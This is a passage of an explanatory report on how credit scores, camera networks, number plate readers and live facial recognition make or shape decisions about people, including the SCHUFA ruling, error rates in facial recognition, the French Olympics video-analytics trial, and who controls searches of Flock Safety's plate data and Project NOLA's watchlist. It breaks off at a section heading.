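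One lender's example doesn't show how much the two scores usually differ. A higher score on one scale also doesn't make the borrower a better risk, because the same number may correspond to a different chance of default on each scale. If people with a VantageScore of 708 default more often than people with a FICO score of 708, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now take on more risk for the same fee. If the two groups default equally often, the old deduction overcharged borrowers with VantageScores. Repayment records will eventually show which is the case.

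Lenders took up the new score quickly. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* reports that 37% of conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter included a VantageScore in September 2026, though some of those lenders may still have relied on FICO. Pennymac, for example, requires both scores when it buys a VantageScore loan from another lender.

Pulte accuses FICO of raising its price per score by 1,800% since 2020. In October 2026 FICO said it would hold its wholesale price at $10 for lenders and brokers in one of its programmes. That may be a response to competition, although the credit bureaus also gain from the competition. A lender that chooses VantageScore must order it from all three bureaus, which sell the credit reports whichever score the lender picks. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' group, wants FHFA to require only one score for borrowers at 700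 or above. A trade group for the data industry says reports from all three bureaus are critical to the mortgage industry's safety.

### When the score is itself the decision

In the SCHUFA case, decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered who is responsible for a refusal when one company calculates the score and another rejects the applicant. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

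If that was right, she had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender had refused her but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had decided nothing. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

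In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation when the score plays a determining role in whether a bank lends. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that the credit agency SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the effect on the person, the CJEU relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden court that banks refuse a consumer with too low a score "in almost all cases".

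The judges also pointed out that if the score were only a preparatory step, the bureau would not owe OQ the information that the law requires about automated decisions, and the bank generally could not supply it.

The judgment still allows credit scoring, but where lenders rely heavily on a score, the bureau needs one of the legal grounds in Article 22, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant provision covers using scores but not producing them.

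Whether a score counts as a decision thus depends partly on how the bureau's customers use it, which the bureau does not control. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain SCHUFA score fits the judgment closely. The German banks that HIIG described are a harder case, because they combine the bureau's score with other data in their own models. If the bureau's score dominates such a model, it may still be decisive. To find out, a court would have to check how often the bank approves people with low scores, which would require the bank's records as well as the bureau's.

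### What happens when lenders share a supplier

A company that supplies scores or software to many lenders can affect an applicant's chances at all of them. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three lenders, and each lender refuses 20% of them. If the lenders' decisions are statistically independent, the chance that all three refuse a given person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so about eight people get no loan. If the lenders share one rule, they all refuse the same 200 people, and those 200 get no loan.

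Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they are all trying to predict the same thing. Suppose 800 of the applicants would repay and 200 would default, and each lender refuses 10% of the good customers and 60% of the bad ones. Each lender then refuses 80 good customers and 120 bad ones, which is still 20% of applicants. If the lenders share a model, they all refuse the same 80 good customers. If they use three separate models whose errors are independent, all three refuse only about one good customer and 43 bad ones, so 4.4% of applicants get no loan.

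The separate models approve loans for 79 more good customers, but also for 77 more people who default. Using the earlier example's gain of 300 per good loan and loss of 2,700 per default, the additional good loans earn 23,700 and the bad ones lose 207,900. Lenders would respond by tightening their thresholds or raising their rates, and some of the 79 would again go without loans.

"Algorithmic monoculture" is researchers' term for many decision-makers using the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses "outcome homogenization" to describe the same people repeatedly getting the bad outcome, and hypothesises that sharing components makes this more common. The component can be a whole model or part of one, so lenders with different models can still share an error if they buy the same score. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) names lending among the fields where monoculture is spreading,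 partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. It also reports an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that shutting someone out everywhere is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

The largest test so far comes from hiring. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Of the applicants who tried for ten positions, pymetrics' software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than if the decisions had been independent. An earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, found no more of these across-the-board rejections than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues also ran applicants through the models for jobs they had not applied for. Every applicant would have passed at least one, but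 a person would have needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

This is partly because some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by another. pymetrics also kept each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one bad session could hurt many applications. A wrong entry in a credit file can do the same to a borrower, since every lender that orders the file receives it. However, no comparable study has followed loan applicants from lender to lender. Lenders can also check their predictions against repayments, so their models may agree because the predictions are accurate.

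### The case for a shared model

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If 90 firms have one job each and 100 people want one, ten end up without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Someone the first firm passes over may be the next firm's top choice. Hedden and Raghavan extend this to lending because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and each borrower can take on only so much debt.

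They concede that the argument fails if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score. A shared rule then does exclude more people, because separate rules increase the total number accepted. Much lending works this way. A lender that accepts default risks below 10% approves every applicant under that limit, however many there are, and a mortgage lender that sells its loans can soon use the money to make more. The fixed-supply argument fits a small lender with a limited budget better than it fits the US mortgage market.

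Their case on accuracy is stronger. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates. Firms that each made their own estimate chose better candidates than firms that shared a single estimate of the same quality. But firms that shared an average of all the separate estimates did best. A lender that uses a model trained on many lenders' loans may benefit similarly, especially if it is too small to have seen many defaults itself. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical, because somebody has to collect all the information first.

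Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared lending rule can keep lenders from discovering their mistakes. If lenders use different rules, one may approve applicants the others refuse and find that they are good customers. Under a shared rule, no lender approves those applicants, so the mistake can last. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate groups of decision-makers were less likely than one large group to overlook the better of two options. A little deliberate experimentation largely solves the problem. For example, a lender could approve a small random share of applicants just below its threshold. But that lender would bear the losses, while its competitors might share the benefit.

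A shared model can also make discrimination easier to find, since outcomes depend on one algorithm rather than on the interaction of many. The pymetrics data supports this only in part. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Researchers at pymetrics had published only these combined figures. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test. They could do this because one company held the records of 156 employers and agreed to share them.

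Correction can be quick as well. When Fannie Mae removed the 620 minimum, the change applied immediately to new applications from every lender that used Desktop Underwriter. A mistake in the new standard would have affected all of those lenders just as quickly. An individual lender could have approved the affected borrowers and kept the loans on its own books, but only Fannie Mae, or FHFA by order, could have corrected the rule for everyone.

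## What do camera networks do when nobody is watching?

Most cameras in a large network record without anyone watching. SNCF, the French state railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and only a few dozen people to watch them. These figures come from the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the official evaluation of software that France tried out around the 2024 Olympics. If 50 operators each watched 20 cameras at once, they would see 1,000 cameras, or about one in 70.

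Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, reports that the British Transport Police, who police Britain's railways, can view around 30,000 station cameras from a control centre. Nobody knows the total number of cameras on the network, because 25 train companies each ran their own and kept no central register.

An unwatched camera can still deter an offender who can't tell whether anyone is looking, and its recording may help the police afterwards. Researchers have measured both effects.

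### What unwatched recording achieves

The main evidence on deterrence is a review of 40 years of evaluations, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019). It found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime where cameras were installed, with the largest and most consistent effects in car parks. Schemes in which staff actively monitored the cameras had larger effects than passive ones. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) still treated the 2019 review as the most recent systematic review.

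The comparison between active and passive schemes doesn't isolate the effect of live monitoring. A town that pays for operators may also pay for better lighting and more patrols, and Piza and colleagues found that cameras worked better when combined with several other measures. Ashby cites a 2014 consultants' report for Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales, which found cameras valuable for solving crimes but recommended ending live monitoring because it neither prevented crime nor improved the first response.

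Ashby's own study is about solving crimes. From 2010 the British Transport Police required supervisors to record at the end of each investigation whether CCTV had been useful and, if not, why. Ashby analysed the 251,195 crimes recorded from 2011 to 2015, and supervisors had answered for about 98% of them.

| What happened with the footage | Share of crimes |
|---|---|
| It was useful | 29.4% |
| No camera covered the place | 29.2% |
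| Officers did not request the recording | 20.1% |
| Officers watched it, but it did not show the incident | 10.5% |
| The picture was too poor | 4.9% |
| The system recorded over it before anyone collected it | 2.9% |
| The camera system was faulty | 2.4% |
| Officers requested or received the wrong images | 0.5% |

Police solved 55.7% of robberies when the footage was useful and 8.9% when it wasn't. That gap probably overstates the cameras' effect. A supervisor who has just closed a case with the help of clear footage will naturally call it useful, and cases with good footage may have had other good evidence too. Ashby warns that the data can't establish causation. For drug offences, where officers often find the evidence in a search, useful footage made no significant difference.

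Recordings from car parks had 59% lower odds of being useful than recordings from stations. A driver who returns after a day to find a broken window can't tell the police when it was broken, so somebody has to look through many hours of video. The cameras may therefore prevent more crime in car parks than they help to solve.

*How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?*, an Australian study published after Ashby's, found that two-thirds of investigators received footage of a suspect but only one-third received footage of the incident. One in three had trouble with picture quality or coverage.

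### The policy of a camera that only records

A camera network that only records still applies a policy, which consists mostly of where the cameras stand, how long the system keeps recordings and who may retrieve them. Ashby's table gives some idea of the effect of each choice. Camera placement left 72,042 crimes without footage, retention limits left another 7,239, and officers' decisions not to request a recording left another 49,647.

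On the British railways, the train companies ran the cameras, but the police decided whether to look at the recordings. They were more likely to obtain footage when investigating serious crimes. UK camera operators can give recordings to the police without a warrant. Recordings on trains often didn't last as long as those in stations, so if a passenger was slow to report a theft on a train, the footage could already be gone.

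Longer retention helps investigators, but it exposes everybody else on the recording for longer. Clarke (2022), in *Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence to Surveillance*, considers it far less intrusive to film once at a protest and delete the video after 48 hours than to make repeated recordings that the authorities can analyse later. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, argued that access rules should vary with the type of camera but that retention periods should be harmonised.

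For a long time, the labour of watching recordings also limited their use. Few investigators will watch a week of video to find a stolen bag. Software removes much of this limit because it can examine every frame as it arrives or search stored recordings later.

### How a number plate reader works

A number plate reader is a camera with software that turns plates into text. The camera photographs each passing vehicle, often in infrared light so it also works at night. The software finds the plate in the picture, separates the characters and matches each one to a letter or digit. It stores the text with the time and place, compares it with a list of wanted vehicles, and produces an alert if there is a match.

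If the software reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a whole seven-character British plate correctly about 93% of the time (0.99⁷). A misread plate usually matches nothing on the list, so if the car is wanted, it passes without an alert. A misreading causes a false alert only if the wrong text matches another vehicle on the list.

Even an accurate plate reading can lead to a mistaken stop. The plate identifies the car, not the driver, and the list may be out of date, for example if an owner has recovered a stolen car but it is still listed.

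Plate readers commonly store records of all the vehicles they scan, including those that match no watchlist. A single camera on a road with 20,000 vehicles a day would hold 600,000 records after 30 days. The police can then look up where a car was last Tuesday, even if it was on no list at the time. In networks such as those of the US company Flock Safety, they can search the records of many cameras at once.

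### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition starts with a watchlist. The British Transport Police, who began a trial at London stations in February 2026, list people wanted by the police or courts and people under court-imposed conditions. The software converts each photograph on the list into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.

Cameras then film an area such as a station concourse. The software finds each face in the video, makes a template of it and scores its similarity to every template on the watchlist. Some British forces set the threshold at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The government's table for port checks, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), lists 0.64. If no score reaches the threshold, the software deletes the template and the image of the face.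 If a score does reach it, the software alerts a nearby officer, who compares the picture with the person and decides whether to approach them.

When an image causes an alert, the British Transport Police delete it within 24 hours. But they keep the ordinary video from the same cameras for 31 days, so passers-by who matched nobody are still on the recording, even though the system keeps no biometric template of them.

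POST also describes how police use the technology after an incident. They take an image of a face from CCTV, a phone or social media and search for it among more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 of these retrospective searches in 2024, while live systems scanned 4.6 million faces.

On 12 December 2025, the police in Manchester city centre scanned 40,766 faces and checked them against a watchlist of 9,233 people, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). That makes about 376 million pairs of faces to compare. The software produced 15 alerts, none recorded as false, and the police arrested one person. A longer watchlist gives the software more chances both to find a wanted person and to flag a lookalike.

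### Why rare errors can still make up most alerts

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the software detects 90% of those ten and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, it gives nine true alerts and about ten false ones. More than half of the people officers approach are then the wrong people, despite the low rate of false matches.

In general, if N people pass, w of them are on the watchlist, d is the share of those whom the software detects and f is the rate of false alerts among the others, then

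share of alerts that are true = (w × d) / (w × d + (N − w) × f).

With the numbers above, 9 of the 19 alerts are true, or 47%. If the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 people instead, it gives about 100 false alerts along with the same nine true ones, so 8% of alerts are true. The share also depends on how many passers-by are on the list. If the police use the same software with the lower error rate in a place where 100 of the 100,000 passers-by are on the list, they get 90 true alerts and about ten false ones, so 90% are true.

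A police force can describe the same performance with very different percentages. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police in London had 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003% of the faces scanned. As a share of alerts, it is about 0.5%. Passers-by can use the first figure to judge how likely they are to be stopped by mistake, and officers can use the second to judge how far to trust an alert.

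### What police deployments have found

Current deployments have a far lower rate of false alerts than the example. The Met scanned more than three million faces in 2024–25 and had about one false alert per 300,000 faces. It also had nearly 70 true alerts per 100,000 faces, compared with nine in the example. Both differences help explain why almost all of its alerts were correct.

The Met has since tried cameras fixed to lampposts in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them in six months and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force reported one false alert but has not released the full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) gives results from the railway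 trial up to September. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) repeats police figures from a five-month trial in Australia that ended on 31 October 2026.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 32 |
| Metropolitan Police, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 37 |
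| British Transport Police, London stations | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Australia Police | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 | about 9 |

The station trial had about as low a rate of false alerts as Croydon, but it cost £320,000 and led to no arrests. By June it had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

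The lack of matches may mean that hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or that the software missed those who did. Deployment records can't settle this, because nobody knows which wanted people walked by unnoticed. Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026) reports that the force moved some deployments to Underground stations in August and extended the trial until November.

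Arrests also understate the number of correct matches. The Met had 2,067 true alerts and 962 arrests. Some people are on a watchlist because a court has set conditions on them, and they may be complying. In Western Australia, alerts led officers to 146 registered sex offenders and to ten people for welfare checks, in addition to the arrests. If each of these outcomes came from a separate alert and there were no other correct alerts, the nine false alerts were about 3% of the total. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, again as a share of all faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. The police commissioner said nobody was arrested because of the false alerts, but each led officers to approach someone.

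### Whose faces the software gets wrong

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether chance is a plausible explanation depends on who walked past the cameras. Suppose every passer-by was equally likely to cause a false alert. If half of them were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5.5% of the time. If 40% were Black, the figure would be about 1.2%. The watchlist matters too, because a false match requires a similar face on the list. A list with many young Black men would produce more false matches for young Black men in the crowd, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Ten cases are too few to separate these causes.

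Controlled tests are better for measuring accuracy, because the testers know who is in front of the camera and can count misses as well as false matches. The Met and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test NEC's NeoFace M40, an algorithm that the British Transport Police also use. POST reports that the laboratory's 2023 analysis found that performance had improved substantially on earlier years and did not differ between population groups. The laboratory also recommended a threshold that keeps false alerts and unequal effects low, and a force that chose a lower one could not rely on the same result.

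The result also does not carry over to other software. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, a 2025 test of a tool that police use for retrospective searches, found more false positives for Black and Asian faces. Black women had the highest false positive percentage, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8. The government has asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Essex Police paused their live system in March 2026 to look into possible bias, according to *UK Police Forces continue Facial Recognition deployments*, a blog post by the security supplier Tensor.

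### Software that looks for events

Video analytics software looks for events, such as someone entering a closed area or a crowd becoming too dense. A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of such software at large sporting, cultural and recreational events. The software used in the trial could not identify anyone. Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used it at 33 events, on about 800 cameras in about 70 places.

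The supplier first trains the algorithm on many short video clips, each labelled to show whether it contains the event, such as a person falling. Staff then set up each camera separately. They draw a zone on the picture, such as the railway track beyond a platform edge, and choose which events to detect and the thresholds. A crowd-density threshold, for example, might be more than ten people standing at more than five per square metre. The software then analyses the live video. When it detects an event, it sends an operator an alert with the type of event and the camera. The operator looks at the picture and decides what to do.

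In the French trial, alerts did not mark which part of the picture had triggered them. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred not to have one so that its staff would examine the whole scene. The software also did not learn from the cameras once it was in use, so a shadow that caused a false alert could cause another the next day.

The Comité d'évaluation judged the software's technical performance broadly satisfactory for intrusions, movement in the wrong direction and crowd density. Results were uncertain for sudden crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and guns, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. During set-up, the Paris police found that the software confused a person on the ground with any object of similar size, and dropped the detection of fallen people before the operational phase.

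Many false alerts occurred because cameras flatten a scene. A passenger standing on a platform can appear to be on the track because their head and chest overlap the track in the picture. Reflections and shadows also caused false alerts, as did branches, animals and insects at Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site. Heavy rain at the start of the Games forced operators to switch off some cameras they had set up in good weather.

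False alerts aren't always easy to define. If a maintenance worker enters a closed area, the software correctly detects a person, but the operator has no use for the alert. If a suitcase stands alone for a minute while its owner waits just outside the picture, the software follows its instructions by flagging it, even though the suitcase isn't abandoned. Each operator in the trial used its own definitions, so their percentages are hard to compare.

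The transport operators also chose settings to keep the number of alerts manageable. RATP required at least 30 seconds between alerts of the same kind from the same zone. Even so, one zone could produce up to 120 alerts an hour, enough to keep one person busy. For crowd movements, RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. SNCF reported that 100% of its density alerts during the Games were correct, based on only five gatherings.

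A high threshold makes alerts more reliable but also makes the software miss more events, and the operators rarely measured how many it missed. To measure this, someone has to watch the same video and note what the software did not detect. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in a closed area, but nobody had checked whether other patrols had gone through undetected. The committee asked for a check, which found that there had been only two patrols. It had also wanted staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform, to test whether the software detected them.

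The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real". The alerts led to few interventions, and the software added least where many police were already present, as during the Olympics. Someone must also be free to respond to each alert, so software that monitors 800 cameras doesn't solve the staff shortage. Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, writes that neither members of parliament nor the committee thought the software had contributed significantly to security at the Games. A report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, concluded that the trial did not show whether such software is worth using. Parliament has nevertheless taken up the trial again in its work on a bill for the 2030 Winter Games.

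## Who decides whom the cameras look for and who may search them?

Someone must decide which people and vehicles a camera network looks for, and who may search its records. Neither decision arose in the French trial because its software could not identify anyone. For number plate readers and facial recognition, the decision-maker may be a police administrator who ticks a box, a private citizen or a national government.

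The table compares four arrangements. Flock Safety is a US company that supplies number plate readers to thousands of police departments. Project NOLA is a private non-profit that runs live facial recognition in New Orleans. Iran's government uses cameras and a reporting app to enforce its headscarf rules. British police forces run live facial recognition under rules they tightened after losing a court case.

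| Network | Set | Change | Inspect | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Each police department, within state law; Flock sets the defaults | The department, for its own cameras; Flock, for the software | Departments and Flock, through search logs; outsiders, mostly through records requests | The department, by ending its contract; state officials, for unlawful access |
| Project NOLA | Its founder | Its founder | Its founder; camera owners see their own footage | Its founder; camera owners, by unplugging; the police chief, for her own officers only |
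| Iran | The state | The state | The state; UN investigators only from abroad | The state's leadership |
| British police | Each force, within national guidance and general law | The same | The data protection regulator and the courts | The force, the courts or Parliament |

### Flock Safety and the "local decision"

Flock began in 2017 by selling cameras to homeowners' associations. It now has more than 120,000 cameras across the US, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Police rely largely on other authorities' lists for automatic alerts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions the FBI's stolen-vehicle files and alerts for missing children and elderly people.

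The fiercer dispute is over searches of the stored records, which cover every passing car. Officers can search by plate number, colour, make, bumper sticker or roof rack, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), chief executive Garrett Langley called sharing these records "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Each department's administrator can keep the data in-house or share it with named departments, everyone within a certain radius or the whole state. The department can also join National Lookup, which lets members search each other's cameras for one complete plate number.

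Departments make these choices from options that Flock designed. Christopher Bruce of the Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) writes in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta surveillance is more vast than you think* (2026) that nationwide sharing is the default, while Flock describes National Lookup as something departments opt into. Either way, a department that refuses to share nationally also gives up a search tool that becomes more useful with each department that joins. According to the ACLU, Flock told a US senator that 75% of its police customers had enrolled.

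### How the border agency got in

In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The officer gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered more than 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal. Garrett Langley, chief executive of the camera company Flock Safety, replied that her family had reported her missing and that she had never been under criminal investigation. Later reporting, cited by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, found that police had considered charging her.

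The case prompted Illinois to check who was using its data. A 2023 state law forbids sharing plate data with police who are investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, checked a sample of 12 police agencies, the broadcaster WAND reported. In August 2025 he announced that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had gained access to Illinois cameras, and he ordered Flock to shut off that access. He also said that Flock's leaders had been unaware of the company's pilot programme with CBP, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*.

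U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras nationwide. One police department told reporters it hadn't understood that it was sharing with the agency, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. Flock admitted giving out inaccurate information. It paused its federal pilots, then put federal users in a separate category, outside statewide and nationwide searches.

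The Washington researchers requested search logs and sharing settings from police across their state. At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol, which is part of CBP. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it. In a few cases, local officers had run searches for immigration agencies. Washington law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement.

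The study could not establish how the Border Patrol gained access to the ten departments' data. The departments may have ticked the box for National Lookup without realising who would get access, or Flock may have opened their data without asking. The first explanation fits Langley's account of local choice better, but it would still mean that the departments did not understand what they were choosing. At least six agencies' logs contained no Border Patrol searches, so the access was not universal.

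Giannoulias soon found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, had shared plate data with CBP through a system supplied by Motorola rather than Flock, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

### Who reads the logs

Flock keeps a permanent record of every search, so a department can check who has searched its cameras. But when the Washington researchers asked for these logs, some records officers did not seem to know how to get them. The city of Sedro-Woolley replied that no records existed because it had never run the reports.

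A department can miss unauthorised searches even if it reads its reports. In Pflugerville, a Texas town of about 68,000 people, a resident learned through a records request that 459 outside agencies had searched the town's data in six months, although the town had authorised only 83. A spokesperson said that a bug had let the records appear in national searches and that Flock's monthly dashboard had not shown it, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*. The town ended its contract and covered its 28 cameras.

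Outside agencies made 1.6 million searches of Pflugerville's data in that time, compared with 5,078 by the town's own police. Few of those outside searches were about Pflugerville. If an officer in Ohio searches 5,000 networks for one plate, that one search is recorded in 5,000 logs. The number of agencies with access is therefore a better measure of the town's loss of control than the number of searches.

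According to Tech Brew, WIRED reported in August 2026 that Alpharetta, a suburb of Atlanta, shared its data with more than 2,000 outside organisations, including colleges, airports and Florida's wildlife commission. No administrator could check the staff and purposes of each one.

Flock's own staff can also view the cameras. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that Flock sales employees showed police elsewhere the live cameras of Dunwoody, another Atlanta suburb, including one in a children's gymnastics room. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *‘Communities are watching’* (2026) reports that Flock said Dunwoody was a demonstration partner and had authorised selected employees. The city council later unanimously approved several Flock-related contracts.

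### What Flock changed in August 2026

Langley (2026) announced several changes on 13 August 2026 in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Some are optional settings for customers, and others become compulsory for police by the end of the year.

| Change | What Flock does | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Lowers the default from 30 days to seven | Existing customers keep their current period, and any customer may choose a longer one if the law allows |
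| Offence filter | Lets a department block outside searches for chosen offences | Switching the filter on |
| Case codes | Requires a code for every police search, except in emergencies | Checking that the search belongs to the case and that emergencies were real |
| Audit Assistance | Flags abnormal searches | Investigating what it flags |
| Automatic suspension | Locks out a user whose searches meet set criteria | Deciding whether to restore access |

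The retention change could make the largest difference. The camera in the earlier example, on a road with 20,000 vehicles a day, would hold 140,000 records instead of 600,000. But Flock's new default applies in a city that already has a contract only if the city adopts it. State law can be much stricter: New Hampshire requires deletion after three minutes, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island's *Letter* (2026), so the same camera would hold about 40 records there.

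The ACLU (2026) called shorter retention a possible step in the right direction, but it recommends 48 hours. It worries about "Evidence Mode", which lets police keep data longer when an investigation needs it. Langley's post describes detectives preserving specific data, which would be fairly narrow. But the ACLU quotes another Flock statement that the company preserves data when a search is tied to a case number. If this happens automatically, it could undo much of the seven-day limit, since nearly every search will soon need a case code.

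The ACLU also doubts that compulsory codes will stop improper searches. Flock had earlier tried to block searches with forbidden purposes, but officers got around this by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. The offence filter has the same weakness because it relies on officers to state the true offence. A code from the department's records system is harder to invent than a vague reason, but an officer could still use a real case's code for a private search.

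Misuse is a documented problem. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that the Washington Post found nearly 50 cases of officers charged with or accused of unauthorised searches, many of them for partners, former partners or relatives. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 200 incidents with plate readers, including wrongful stops. Police in Savannah, Georgia, used Flock's audit function to identify misuse and fired six employees. The function can therefore work, but the ACLU points out that nobody knows whether it catches 95% of offenders or 5%.

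Of these changes, automatic suspension depends least on a customer's diligence, because Flock's software acts before anybody has read a report. However, the administrator who decides whether to end the suspension works for the same department as the officer. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, wants searches to require a warrant, so that a judge, rather than the police, would decide whether to allow each one.

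A city can also cancel its contract. Rankin and Lauer, citing a campaign group's count, report that more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or turned off cameras between January and mid-August 2026. Florida's transport department later ordered police to remove plate readers from state highways. But cancelling stops only the city's own cameras. Its residents still pass cameras belonging to neighbouring towns and shopping centres, many of which share their data with police.

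### A private watchlist in New Orleans

Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the camera network Project NOLA in 2009. Residents and businesses host its cameras and pay fees, and the video goes to an office on a university campus. By late 2025 the network had more than 5,000 cameras, about 200 of them with live facial recognition, and a watchlist of about 250 people, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). On busy days the software produced hundreds of alerts.

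The city had no contract with Project NOLA. Individual officers downloaded an app and signed up for alerts, as Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports. The officers received these alerts from early 2023 until April 2025.

A 2022 city ordinance allowed facial recognition only to investigate violent crimes or find missing people, and banned its use as a general surveillance tool. Officers were supposed to exhaust other methods first and get a supervisor's permission. A state centre then searched for the face, and several of its staff had to agree on a match. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reports that officers made only 19 such requests in 2023, and that one produced a useful match. Investigators complained of delays, whereas Project NOLA's app sent a name and location within moments, which gave officers a reason to prefer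 it.

At least 34 arrests followed the alerts, but none appeared in the quarterly reports that the ordinance required, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The council had the right to inspect police use of facial recognition, but for two years the police left the main use out of the reports they sent the council.

Lagarde told the Washington Post that police could not add people to the watchlist or remove them. They could still influence it. He told Axios that Project NOLA took names from police press releases and social media alerts. In *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025), he said he updated the list at the special request of state and federal agencies. He also added people on his own initiative if they seemed to be involved in serious crime. Privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber says that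 staff looked up an arrested person's associates on social media and added their pictures. None of these people had a formal way to learn that they were on the list or to get off it.

### Who could switch it off

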